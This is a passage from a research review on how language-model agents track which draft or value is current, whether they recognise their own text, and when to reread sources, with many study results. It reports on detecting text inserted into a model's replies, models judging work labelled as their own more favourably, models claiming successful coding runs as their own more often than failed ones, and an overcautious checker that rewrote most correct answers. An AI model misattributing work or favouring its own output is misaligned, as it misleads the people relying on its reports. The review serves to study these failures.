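More reasoning removed these errors. GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort sorted every list of presidents perfectly, including the longest, which had 43 names. So did Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it could reason at length before answering. At minimal effort, GPT-5 did about as badly on long lists as GPT-4.1. Those models are now more than a year old, and sorting dated items is probably no longer an obstacle. Models have also seen the sequence of presidents many times in training. Undated drafts are a different problem because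 the model must first infer the order of each pair from clues.

Jurczak tested fifteen language models on a task closer to that problem. Each model received a table of readings from 37 handwritten copies of a Finnish text and had to group the copies into families. Volunteers had made the copies so that the true copying history would be known. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 83.3 out of 100 over three runs, slightly above the 79.1 to 82.3 scored by Jurczak's exact method. Every other model that returned a tree scored at least 7 points below that method.

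The reasons the models gave were less reliable. Jurczak checked 306 pieces of evidence that eight models cited, and only 41% were readings that the whole group shared and no other copy had. The model with the best trees mostly cited evidence of little value. So an agent may group drafts correctly even when its explanation is wrong, and a persuasive explanation doesn't guarantee that the grouping is right.

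Models may also trust wrong dates. In *Put the World Back*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave models six to eight news summaries, a series of scores for conflict and cooperation, and a list of times in random order. The models had to choose the true order of the events from four options. GLM-5.3-Flash's accuracy was 52% with the correct times but 32% with times that didn't belong to the events, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

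The model noted that something didn't fit in 36% of the runs with wrong times and 11% of the runs with correct times, so it would probably have raised some of the objections in the first group even if the times had been correct. These percentages are approximate because another language model classified the reasoning, and a second one agreed with it on only 30 of 36 sampled runs.

In a second task, the model had to fill a gap in the record of a basketball game. Huang and colleagues gave each event the time of another event and sorted the record by these wrong times. GLM-5.3-Flash's score fell from 97% to 87%, and it noticed the mismatch in only 1% of runs. When the researchers removed the times and kept the true order, it still scored 95%. Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern, so for both models wrong times did more harm than missing times. If this carries over to drafts, a harness that labels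 an old draft with the date someone copied it could do more harm than one that adds no label.

Results on the news task may overstate how well models would do this with drafts. When the times were correct, GLM-5.3-Flash most often chose its answer by recalling when a story had happened and matching that to the list. A model can't do the same for a draft it wrote this morning, because the draft wasn't in its training data.

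None of these studies gave a model several undated drafts of its own and asked which came first. Such a test would be easy to build, because a harness that keeps a full log already has the drafts and their true order. It should include drafts that the user rejected or restored. Otherwise a model could do well just by assuming that the better draft is newer.

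## Can a model tell which text is its own, and what follows if it can?

An agent that can't tell which of two drafts is newer may still try to tell who wrote them, and then trust the one it wrote itself. There are three kinds of evidence for authorship. The first is the text's *label*, such as its placement by the harness in an earlier *assistant turn*, the part of a conversation that holds the model's replies. The second is the text's *style*. The third is how the model's *internal signals*, such as its confidence in the next word, change as it reads. Researchers can measure these signals even when the model doesn't report them.

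The label is usually right, but it shows only where someone put the text. A developer can write words into an assistant turn that the model never produced. A user can switch models halfway through a conversation, so the earlier replies come from a different one. With an agent's drafts, it is probably more common for the model's own text to be labeled as someone else's. A draft that the model saved to a file comes back as a tool result, and one that a user pastes in arrives as the user's message.

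### Recognising style

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-recognition as recognising one's own traces without contextual memory. After compaction, a model often has a draft but no record of writing it, so it can only use regularities in the text to tell whether the draft is its own.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500, then showed the texts to every model. When asked whether they had written a text, the models were right 82% of the time on average for the shorter texts and 72% for the longer ones. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, because nine in ten texts came from other models. When asked to pick the writer from a list of all ten, the models were right 10% to 11% of the time, and guessing would have given 10%.

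For the longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, though those models had written only 40% of the texts. In their reasoning, some models often linked good writing to those families. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it contained "not merely", a phrase typical of Gemini, which had written the text. On the yes-or-no question, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because its reasoning was that it shouldn't claim authorship without certainty, so some of the failure may come from caution.

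The best models have become much better at identifying the source of a text since the near-chance result from 2025, though on a related task. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models and asked which company's model had written each, without giving a list to choose from. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight companies, accuracy was at most 35%, and texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 were usually mistaken for Claude's. But a Claude model that correctly traces a draft to Anthropic still doesn't know whether it wrote the draft in this session or whether a different Claude model did.

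Authorship is harder to identify when a person and a model have both worked on a text. When Desai and colleagues also asked whether a person or an AI had written a document's prose, Claude Fable 5.2 was right at least 96% of the time in most cases, but only 81% of the time when a model had written up or polished a person's ideas. Some of those edits had changed just a few words. Agents more often encounter the reverse, a model's draft in which a user has fixed a sentence, and such a small fix may be just as hard to notice.

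### Signals that don't reach the answer

A model gives every possible next token a probability. *Entropy* measures how widely it spreads those probabilities:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all possible tokens. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. One model writing more predictable text wouldn't explain this, because all five would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. The gap was close to zero in the smallest models tested and 0.1 to 0.4 in those with around 70 billion parameters.

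The effect comes from *post-training*, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When G. and Lindsey followed one model through its training, they found no gap at the start. After the first stage of post-training, the gap appeared only for text in assistant turns, and after the next stage it appeared elsewhere too. A fully trained model can react differently to its own text even when that text isn't labeled as its own. However, these were older models with simple prompts, and G. and Lindsey didn't test agents, whose own text alternates with files and tool results.

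A model's lower entropy on its own text seems to be partly due to the text containing few surprises for it, and doesn't mean that the model remembers writing the text. G. and Lindsey found an internal representation of surprise, and when they strengthened it artificially, entropy rose.

A model can have such signals and still answer wrongly when asked whether it wrote a text. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out that models that can pick their own text out of a pair often fail when they see one text alone. A single text gives them nothing to compare it with, and it may be predictable just because its subject is simple. Three small models averaged 39% to 49% accuracy on single texts, where guessing would give 50%. Zhou and colleagues then used example texts to learn which patterns in a model's last layer went with its own writing, and used those patterns to steer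 its answers. Accuracy rose to between 66% and 88%, so the layer contained information that the original answers hadn't used. That information may have been about style in general, since one model's patterns also separated human writing from ChatGPT's.

A model can be confident that it wrote a text and still be wrong. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed Llama-3.1-70B one-sentence news summaries and measured the probability it gave to having written them. The probability was 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries, about as high for summaries by a base model, which has had no post-training, and close to zero for summaries by people. It was 0.89 for text the model had written as a librarian, but 0.05 for text it had written as a pirate. The model seems to judge whether it could have written the text in its usual voice, so an agent that wrote a press release in a client's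 style might fail to recognise it.

### Text inserted into a model's reply

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models compare their output with what they had intended to say. The model read a sentence and had to name the word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. It usually said no. Lindsey then repeated the test, adding the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence. The model often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the reply didn't have this effect. So the model's answer depended partly on its internal state before the reply, which Lindsey interprets as a record of its intention. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most clearly, but Lindsey calls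 such abilities "highly unreliable".

G. and Lindsey traced a similar check in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food, started its reply with "Haggis is", and asked whether someone had inserted that opening. The model usually reported the insertion. They then replaced its stored representation of the request with one from "Describe haggis", without changing the reply. For five subjects where detection had worked, the probability of reporting an insertion had been between 0.56 and 0.99. After the replacement, it fell below 0.01 for four of them and to 0.16 for the fifth. The model was apparently checking whether the reply fitted the request.

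This check didn't use the entropy signal. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the change that involved entropy and surprise, the model's verdict stayed the same, but applying the rest reversed it. This is the best evidence that a model's reaction to its own text and its answer when asked about it come from different mechanisms, which would explain why a model can react to that text and still fail to recognise it.

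For an agent's old drafts, the check needs the request that led to the draft, and compaction may have removed that request. A harness can keep the request or a written plan next to the draft so that the model can compare them by reading. A match shows only that the draft fitted the plan at the time, and the user may have changed the plan since.

More natural insertions are harder to detect. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues picked harmless questions, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters, that the model had answered consistently across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on the method, and never flagged untouched text. Better prompting raised detection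 of inserted reasoning to 95%. The model often returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign.

Wang and colleagues found that detection depended heavily on surface clues. Claude models detected inserted reasoning more easily after another model had rewritten it, while imitating the target model's own replies made detection harder. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the test software had added by accident. When models only had to continue a conversation containing a replaced turn, they almost never mentioned the replacement. A harness therefore can't rely on a model to report an old or altered reply in its context.

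### How labels bias judgement

Labels also affect how a model judges text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models act as judges. To keep style out of the experiment, the judges scored sets of 20 story elements that models had chosen from a shared list of 200 sentences. The judges first scored all the sets without labels. Chae and colleagues then formed 40 pairs for each judge, each with one of its own sets and one from another model that it had scored about equally. The judge scored both again, sometimes with the label "your own selection" and sometimes with "another language model". These are the average scores out of 7:

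| Who had chosen the set | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Judges scored sets labelled as their own 0.43 points higher than the others, while the true source made no significant difference. That effect is small compared with the gap between a good draft and a bad one, but it could easily decide between two drafts of similar quality. Six judges both raised scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for the others. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for sets labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the others.

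The bias doesn't always favor text labelled as the judge's own. When the same judges scored research proposals from 1 to 10, the label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models also tend to judge the same work more favorably when it appears as their own earlier turn.

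Chae and colleagues found that judges did not generally prefer their own sets in the round without labels, after adjusting for differences in quality and strictness and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. Hiding authorship when a model compares two drafts therefore seems sensible, although the researchers didn't test whether this works in other settings.

### "I wrote this, so it is current and correct"

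Even if a model correctly recognises a draft as its own, that doesn't show that the draft is current. In the release-note example, the agent may have written both A and B. That is equally likely whichever came first, so authorship is no evidence of their order. The agent also wrote any drafts that the user rejected, and its notes go stale like any others when their source changes.

Users often edit a model's draft, so when two copies differ, the one that sounds less like the model may well be the later one. A model that prefers its own wording would then undo the user's correction.

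Authorship doesn't show that text is correct either. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a user revealed a task bit by bit. They replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale. The user's messages still contained the whole task, so the model could do without its replies, but keeping them shouldn't have lowered the score if they were reliable.

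Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, though most replacements changed nothing. Some of that gain could come from giving the model another try, but a check on one model found a benefit beyond that. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models often do about as well without their earlier replies, and that removing them partly restores performance in maths conversations, perhaps because the model had answered too early to take account of what the user said later.

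These results come from conversations rather than long agent tasks, where earlier turns may hold the only record of a decision or of a message the agent sent. The results are therefore a reason to check old replies, but not to delete them all.

Trusting a draft because it seems to be the model's own can also be circular. On coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found that some models were more likely to claim successful runs as their own than failed ones. If a model attributes a draft to itself because the draft looks good, that attribution adds no evidence that the draft can be trusted.

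Another instance of the same model may also have written the text. If two subagents run the same model as the main agent, their notes may all seem familiar to it, and neither style nor low entropy would reliably show which run wrote which note. The other run may have had different instructions or read an older version of a file, so the main agent again needs to consider what the writer of a note had seen. Even if it decides that another run wrote "release announced", the customers may already have the email.

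## Why do models use an old value when the current one is in view?

In the cases so far, nothing in the context showed which draft came second. Models also make mistakes when the context does show the order. Suppose a user sets a timeout to 30 seconds, changes it to 45 and then to 60, and all three messages are still in the context in the right order. A model asked for the current timeout may still answer 45. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *stale binding* for the error in which a model picks the right variable but returns an old value of it, although the current value is in the context.

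### Repeated changes to one value

In the simplest test, the model reads a list of lines that assign numbers to named variables. Several lines set the same variable, each replacing its previous value, with unrelated lines in between. The model then has to give the variable's current value.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was almost always right when the list set the variable only once. On 20-line lists, it was right 91% of the time with two old values before the current one and 51% of the time with eight. On 80-line lists, these figures fell to 70% and 38%. Altogether it failed on 333 of 900 lists, returning an old value of the same variable in 331 cases and copying a different number from the list in the other two.

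When the model answered with an old value, it usually gave the one just before the current value. With four old values, it did this in 81% of such answers, where random choice would give 25%. So it had some information about the order of the values.

Larger models can handle more changes to a value. GPT-4o failed on 7 of 50 lists with 64 old values. In longer conversations with 256 old values, it returned an old one in 32 of 36 cases, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did more reasoning, got all 36 right. Strong reasoning models therefore no longer have much trouble with simple overwriting, but many agents also use smaller, cheaper models.

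The format of a test can hide a model's use of old values. On a public set of questions about changed preferences, Qwen2.5-7B answered about 70% correctly whether it wrote its own answers or chose from a list. But old preferences made up 82% of its errors when it wrote its own answers and only 29% when it chose from a list.

None of these tests used a model's own drafts. In a draft, the same error might appear as one outdated sentence in otherwise current text, which would be harder to notice than a wrong number.

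### Mentioning the old value again

In another test, users changed their preferences for music, meals or ways of learning. In 600 of the conversations, the user mentioned the last old choice again shortly before the question. Guo and colleagues varied what that late message said and counted how often the model answered with an old value:

| Late message | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The user is still thinking about the old choice | 84.8% | 19.0% |
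| The old choice is no longer current | 25.5% | 0% |
| Neutral text that doesn't mention it | 17.0% | 2.8% |

The first message is ambiguous because someone still thinking about an old choice may be going back to it. That reading may account for much of the 84.8%. The second message doesn't have this ambiguity, and GPT-4o never gave an old value after it.

For Qwen, the position of the mention mattered even with the clear wording. Guo and colleagues moved the "no longer current" message from 20–32 messages before the question to 2–8 messages before it, keeping all the messages the same. Qwen's rate of answering with the old value rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave the old value in either version.

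A more careful question didn't reliably help. Guo and colleagues asked for the most recent explicit update and told the models that later mentions of earlier choices don't count. In the conversations with the ambiguous message, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.7% to 88.7% but lowered Qwen's from 12.3% to 7.3%. They suggest that the phrase "earlier choices" may have drawn Qwen towards the old values.

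### When each change depends on the last

Strong reasoning models did fail on a harder task. A warehouse has 16 slots, each holding one parcel. A log lists 2,048 handoffs in order, and each handoff moves parcels in a cycle among two, three or four slots. Only committed handoffs in the real warehouse count, but the log also contains aborted and trial ones. The model has to name the parcel that ends up in a given slot, without running code. Half of the logs describe software releases instead of parcels but follow the same rules.

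GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and 13 incorrectly, and ran out of output space on the other 9. When the prompt listed the final contents of every slot, both models got all 40 right.

Guo and colleagues note that all 13 wrong answers from Opus 4.8 named a parcel that had been in the slot earlier. This is weak evidence of stale binding. With 16 parcels and hundreds of moves, almost every parcel passes through every slot, so nearly any wrong answer would be an old value. In one failure they traced, Opus 4.8 worked backwards correctly through 210 moves, misread a single cycle, and followed the wrong slot from there. Such a slip in a long calculation is a different problem from choosing 45 seconds when the text plainly says 60.

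These models had much less trouble with ordinary decisions. In one test, reasoning models had to book venues or schedule meetings after the requirements had changed several times. Given the full history, four models each chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. Their remaining answers were missing, cut off or in the wrong format, and no readable answer chose a worse option.

The difference between the full log and the final list still matters for agents, because an agent with one old copy of a file and a hundred later patches is in a similar position to a model reading the warehouse log. A correct intermediate state can shorten the calculation. On four trial logs, Sol went from no correct answers to four when the log included an accurate list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations.

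### The current value is still there

Stale binding can occur even when the model still has information about the current value as it answers. Guo and colleagues tested for this with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They trained the probe to pick the current value from 21 possibilities. In conversations where the model gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels assigned it only 3% to 6%.

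The information was therefore still in the activations. This doesn't show that the model was using the information, because the probe learns its own way of reading the activations, but it suggests that the model failed to select the value.

Selection depends largely on *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier text. A model has many *attention heads*. At each step, a head computes a *query*, a list of numbers for the current position, and compares it with a *key*, a similar list for each earlier position. The better they match, the higher that position's score s. The head then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

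weight of position i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

Positions with larger weights contribute more to what the head passes on.

Guo and colleagues use the term *attention drift* for attention that favours old values over the current one. In Qwen, they measured what share of the attention to old and current values went to the old ones. That share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly, after adjusting for prompt length. In Llama-3.1-8B the difference was only 1.2 points, which could be chance, so this measure doesn't explain Llama's errors. In all five models with reliable comparisons, adding a conflicting update shifted attention towards the old value, even when the model then answered correctly.

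Several old values can also together outweigh the current one. Suppose e^s, where s is the attention score, is 3 for the current value and 1 for each old value. With one old value, the current one gets 3/4 of the attention they share. If its score stays the same, it gets 3/6, or half, with three old values and 3/12, or a quarter, with nine. Guo and colleagues prove that if the existing scores stay fixed, every additional old value lowers the odds of the current value against all the old ones combined.

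The proof uses a simplified one-layer model that copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. This model can't be the whole explanation, because the experiments took the most probable output at each step. In the example with nine old values, the current value has a weight of 3/12 and each old one has 1/12, so the current value is still the most probable answer. The language model would output an old value only if that value scored well individually or later parts of the network changed the balance.

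In at least one case, an old value did score well on its own. Guo and colleagues examined Pythia-160M, a model small enough to analyze one attention head at a time. When it answered with an old value, the strongest old value had a slight advantage over the current one in an important head, with odds of about 1.3 to 1. Together, the old values received 60% of the attention, and the current one received 40%.

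A more recent position doesn't guarantee a higher score either. Many models encode distance by rotating the queries and keys, which makes part of the score rise and fall with distance as a sum of waves. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single wave that repeats every ten positions. If the current value is one position back and the old value is five back, the odds are about 6 to 1 for the current value. If both move five positions further back, the odds become 6 to 1 for the old value, even though the current value is still the more recent one. Real heads combine many waves, and a model can learn to prefer recent text, but this design doesn't ensure that it will.

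### Changing attention changes the answer

To test whether attention causes the errors, Guo and colleagues took 120 prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B had failed and made a matching version of each in which the earlier lines set other variables. The variable in question then had only one value, and the model answered correctly. They then copied individual parts of the successful run into the failed one and measured how much of the gap in answer scores each part closed.

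Copying the keys of the old values restored 49% of the difference, while copying the key of the current value made things worse. Copying activations in the late layers restored 78%, but copying them in the early and middle layers restored nothing. The model thus seems to select a value in its late layers, and the keys of the old values play a large part in that selection.

In Pythia-160M, removing the heads that favoured old values corrected 38% of the errors, compared with 9% for random sets of heads. Guo and colleagues repaired the key of the current value, which fixed 93% of the failures when they asked the question immediately, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came before the question.

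They therefore tried a repair at the moment of answering. Software identifies the current and old values in the conversation, raises the attention scores of the current one, and lowers those of the old ones. The model's weights stay as they are. For comparison, they also tried adding a plain reminder of the current value before the question. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Unchanged | Attention redirected | Reminder added |
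|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 |

Redirecting attention left at least 98% of the already correct answers unchanged. Applying it to random positions had almost no effect, and reversing it lowered accuracy, so the gains come from the particular positions. A simpler version that used the same strength for every prompt raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.7%.

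This repair works only if the software has already identified the current value, and at that point the software could answer the question itself. The repair also needs access to the model's internals, and Guo and colleagues built it for conversations with a fixed set of phrases. The reminder needs no such access, so a harness could add one for any model. Its mixed results with the two Llama models show that even a correct reminder doesn't reliably fix the problem in small models.

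### What a reader without order can achieve

Selecting the latest value requires some information about order. Guo and colleagues prove this as follows. Suppose the context contains m different values of one variable in random order. A reader that picks one by content alone has a 1/m probability of picking the latest.

Say the reader picks 45 seconds. The order is random and had no influence on that choice, so 45 seconds is equally likely to be the first value, the second, or any other. The probability that it's the latest is 1/m. The same is true for every other value the reader could have picked. If it picks value i with probability p_i, its overall chance of success is

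p_1 × 1/m + p_2 × 1/m + … + p_m × 1/m = 1/m,

because the probabilities p_1 to p_m add up to 1. With two values the reader is right half the time, and with five it is right 20% of the time. A cleverer way of choosing doesn't help.

The result holds only if the content gives no hint of the order. Drafts usually contain hints, such as a corrected name or a reply to a comment, so a careful reader can do better than 1/m. A setting that someone keeps switching between 30 and 60 seconds comes closer to meeting the condition. If the harness has shuffled the copies at random, the same limit applies even to a model that tracks positions perfectly, because a copy's position then gives no information about when it was written.

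Models do track positions. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama 3.1 models a whole novel, followed by two 50-word passages from it, and asked which passage had come first. The models were near chance for passages close together and right at least 70% of the time for passages far apart. The models did about as well when the researchers shuffled the novel in four-sentence blocks, so they weren't relying on the plot. Pink and colleagues traced the ability to a signal that varies along a single dimension with position in the text. One attention head retrieves this signal when the passage appears again.

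This signal can mislead a model when copies are reordered. In the shuffled novel, the correct answer was the order on the page, but when an old draft appears below a newer one, the same signal would make the old draft seem later. The signal is also weakest for texts that are close together, as two drafts often are.

Models have a separate signal for when they learned something in training. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, trained a small model on six sets of facts, one after another. A probe could then tell facts in the first set from facts in the last with about 90% accuracy. Training the model again on an old set made that set register as the most recent, so the signal mainly reflects the latest exposure. Because the signal applies to facts stored in the model's weights, it can't be used to date a draft that exists only in the context.

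### Old notes that look new

A model may also choose an old value because something in the context makes it look current. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested four Qwen3 models of different sizes on prompts that contained both the correct value, for example from a calendar, and an outdated note. The three larger models ignored a plain outdated note. When the researchers made the note look increasingly recent, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, went from never following it to always following it.

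Across all combinations of features, dating the note later than the correct entry raised the rate of following it by 56 percentage points in the largest model and 26 in the smallest. A difference of one day was enough. Wrong dates probably affected the larger models more because those models could read the dates correctly. A harness that puts today's date on an old draft could therefore mislead a more capable model more than a less capable one. The effect of wrong dates fits what Huang and colleagues found earlier, that wrong times can do more harm than missing ones. Removing the label that identified the text as a note also made every model more likely to follow it.

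In *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), models with 4 and 8 billion parameters almost never followed a plain outdated note when a current one was also present, mainly because they could compare the two. The 4-billion model solved 85% of the tasks with no note but only 10% when the outdated note was the only one, so it didn't check the note by redoing the work. If compaction keeps an old result and drops its replacement, a small model may accept the old one.

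### Changes that nobody announces

In the tests so far, some line in the context states the new value, but people often reveal a change only indirectly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice such changes. Each of its 400 scenarios is hidden in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens and contains an *implicit conflict*, in which a later message makes an earlier one outdated without saying so.

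In a Type I conflict, both messages concern the same fact. For example, a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In a Type II conflict, a change in one fact undermines another. If a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg, advice about cycling there doesn't apply for now.

Chao and colleagues ask three kinds of question about each scenario. The first asks directly whether the old state still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes that it does, and asks for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third mentions neither message and asks for help that depends on the change, such as a commuting plan for the week. These are the percentages of correct answers, with Type I before Type II:

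| Model | Direct question | Question that assumes the old state | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored highest of the models tested, usually recognised the change when asked about it but accepted the old state in most cases where the question assumed it. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) reports a similar gap between recognising a conflict in a user's stored history and acting sensibly on it.

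Questions that assume the old state are probably hard for several reasons. The question mentions the old state again at the end of the context, where such mentions did the most harm in Guo and colleagues' tests. The user is asking for something else, a maintenance plan, so the model can complete the request without considering whether the user still cycles. A good answer also has to contradict the user.

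Memory software adds another difficulty, because the wording of a question that assumes the old state resembles the old message. LightMem, a system that Chao and colleagues examined closely, ranked the old evidence first for 84.5% of these questions, compared with 25.5% of the open requests. Even when LightMem retrieved the new evidence, the model failed 99% of the questions that assumed the old state.

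The scores may somewhat overstate the problem. A user who says in the question that they ride every day may have recovered, and the question is the newest message in the conversation. Some Type II conflicts also rest on weak evidence. In one, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a scorpion in their boot during dry heat. The benchmark counts this as a move, but the user could be travelling. In such cases, it would be sensible for the model to mention the apparent change and ask about it.

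The equivalent for an agent with old drafts is a request to "shorten the backup section of the release note" after the agent has removed that section. If the agent finds an old draft containing the section, it can easily shorten that version and mistakenly put it back in the note. Nobody seems to have tested this with drafts, but the request has the same structure as the questions that models did worst on.

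### Newer models and checking the answer

Later studies used newer models on the same scenarios but changed the setting, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the Type II scenarios into a team task in which one agent leaves, four others change the plan, and the first returns. With Gemini 3 Flash, the returning agent scored 7.8% with its old memory and 8.8% with an empty one. The best of the simpler methods scored 70.3%, and a method that checked each old record against what changed while the agent was away scored 88.8%.

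In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 short excerpts that software had retrieved from the history. The model scored 39.5% overall, and 21.5% and 12.5% on the two types of question that assumed the old state. Retrieval was part of the problem, since the excerpts contained both the old and the new message in only 58% of scenarios. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

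Sun and He also show why the error is hard to catch by checking a finished answer. A common method is to list the answer's claims and compare each with the evidence. When GPT-5.5 did this, it found the outdated assumption in every answer when the question had stated that assumption, but in only 38% of answers to open requests. For example, a list of weekend ideas can suit someone living in Seattle without saying that the user lives there.

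Their software therefore also starts from a list of what has changed, such as a move from Seattle to Austin, and checks whether the answer fits each change. This check and the repairs that followed raised the score from 39.5% to 73.6%. The full version was overcautious and rewrote 80% of answers in cases where nothing had changed, mostly by adding a question to the user. A version that repaired answers without asking questions scored 72.3% and rewrote 3% of the answers in those cases. An agent could likewise check its own draft against a list of decisions that have changed since it began work, because the draft may depend on an old decision without mentioning it.

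## When should a model read the source again?

A model that can't tell which of two notes is newer can sometimes check the source instead. If release note A gives a timeout of 30 seconds and note B gives 60, the program's settings file shows which value is in force. But reading the file takes time and tokens, and usually nothing will have changed. The model therefore needs a way to decide when rereading is worthwhile, and the harness needs a way to protect the source when the model decides wrongly.

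### What counts as stale

Liu and colleagues define staleness formally. They treat an agent's run as a series of steps. At step i, the agent takes an action, such as reading a file, and receives an observation o_i, which is the text the tool returns. The context at step j, written C_j, holds the prompt and all earlier actions and observations. Let read_j(R) stand for what the agent would get if it read the source R at step j. Then an observation o_i of R is stale at step j exactly when

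o_i ∈ C_j and o_i ≠ read_j(R).

In words, the observation is still in the context, and it differs from what reading the source would return now.

A copy is stale if its source has changed since the model read it, even if that was one second ago. A month-old copy of an unchanged file isn't stale. The model can't settle whether a copy is stale by thinking more carefully, because the source's current state is outside its context. It may find hints of a change, but only a new reading or software that watches the source can confirm it.

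Liu and colleagues count a stale observation as a failure only when the agent treats it as current and produces something that contradicts the source, so old text that the agent never uses does no harm.

The definition covers tool results. A model's draft isn't a reading of a source, but the definition still applies to individual statements in the draft. If note A gives the timeout as 30 seconds, we can compare that with the settings file in the same way. A decision the user made in conversation has no file to compare it with, so the agent has to ask or choose some other way.

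### Forty questions about a changed file

Liu and colleagues tested their software, Concord, on 40 questions from HotpotQA, a collection in which each answer depends on facts from several documents. They saved the documents as files and changed a fact that the answer depended on, such as a date or a name. As soon as the agent had read the altered sentence, the test automatically restored the original. The files were then correct, but the agent's context still held the false version. An answer counted as right if it matched the original files.

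The agent could search, list and read files, and it worked under four conditions. In one, it got no help. In another, the software added an alert to a tool result, saying that a certain file had been modified. In the third, the agent had a tool that displayed the old and new text side by side (a *diff*), and it couldn't answer until it had seen the latest changes. In the last condition, Concord repaired the context itself. Each cell gives the number of correct answers out of 40, followed by the total tokens used, in thousands:

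| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 / 590 | 15 / 409 | 24 / 563 |
| Alert | 26 / 610 | 23 / 431 | 31 / 621 |
| Diff tool | 36 / 1,079 | 31 / 663 | 38 / 903 |
| Concord | 40 / 503 | 40 / 390 | 40 / 525 |
| Files never changed | 40 / 285 | 40 / 220 | 40 / 411 |

The last row shows that all three models could answer every question when nothing changed, so the errors in the other rows come from the old text.

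Liu and colleagues examined GLM 5.2's runs to find out why the alert had helped so little. When the agent read the file again after the alert, it answered correctly in 17 of 18 cases. When it saw the alert but didn't read again, it was right in 2 of 8. In the remaining 14 cases, the alert came only as the agent was trying to submit its answer, and the agent was right in 4. The agents that read again may have had easier questions, but that probably explains little of such a large gap.

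A model that receives an alert knows that a file has changed but not whether the change matters. Its context already contains what looks like a complete answer, so it has little reason to stop and check. The diff tool supplies the missing information, but calling it uses many more tokens. GLM 5.2 called the tool at least twice in 21 of the 40 tasks and used about three times as many tokens as when the files never changed.

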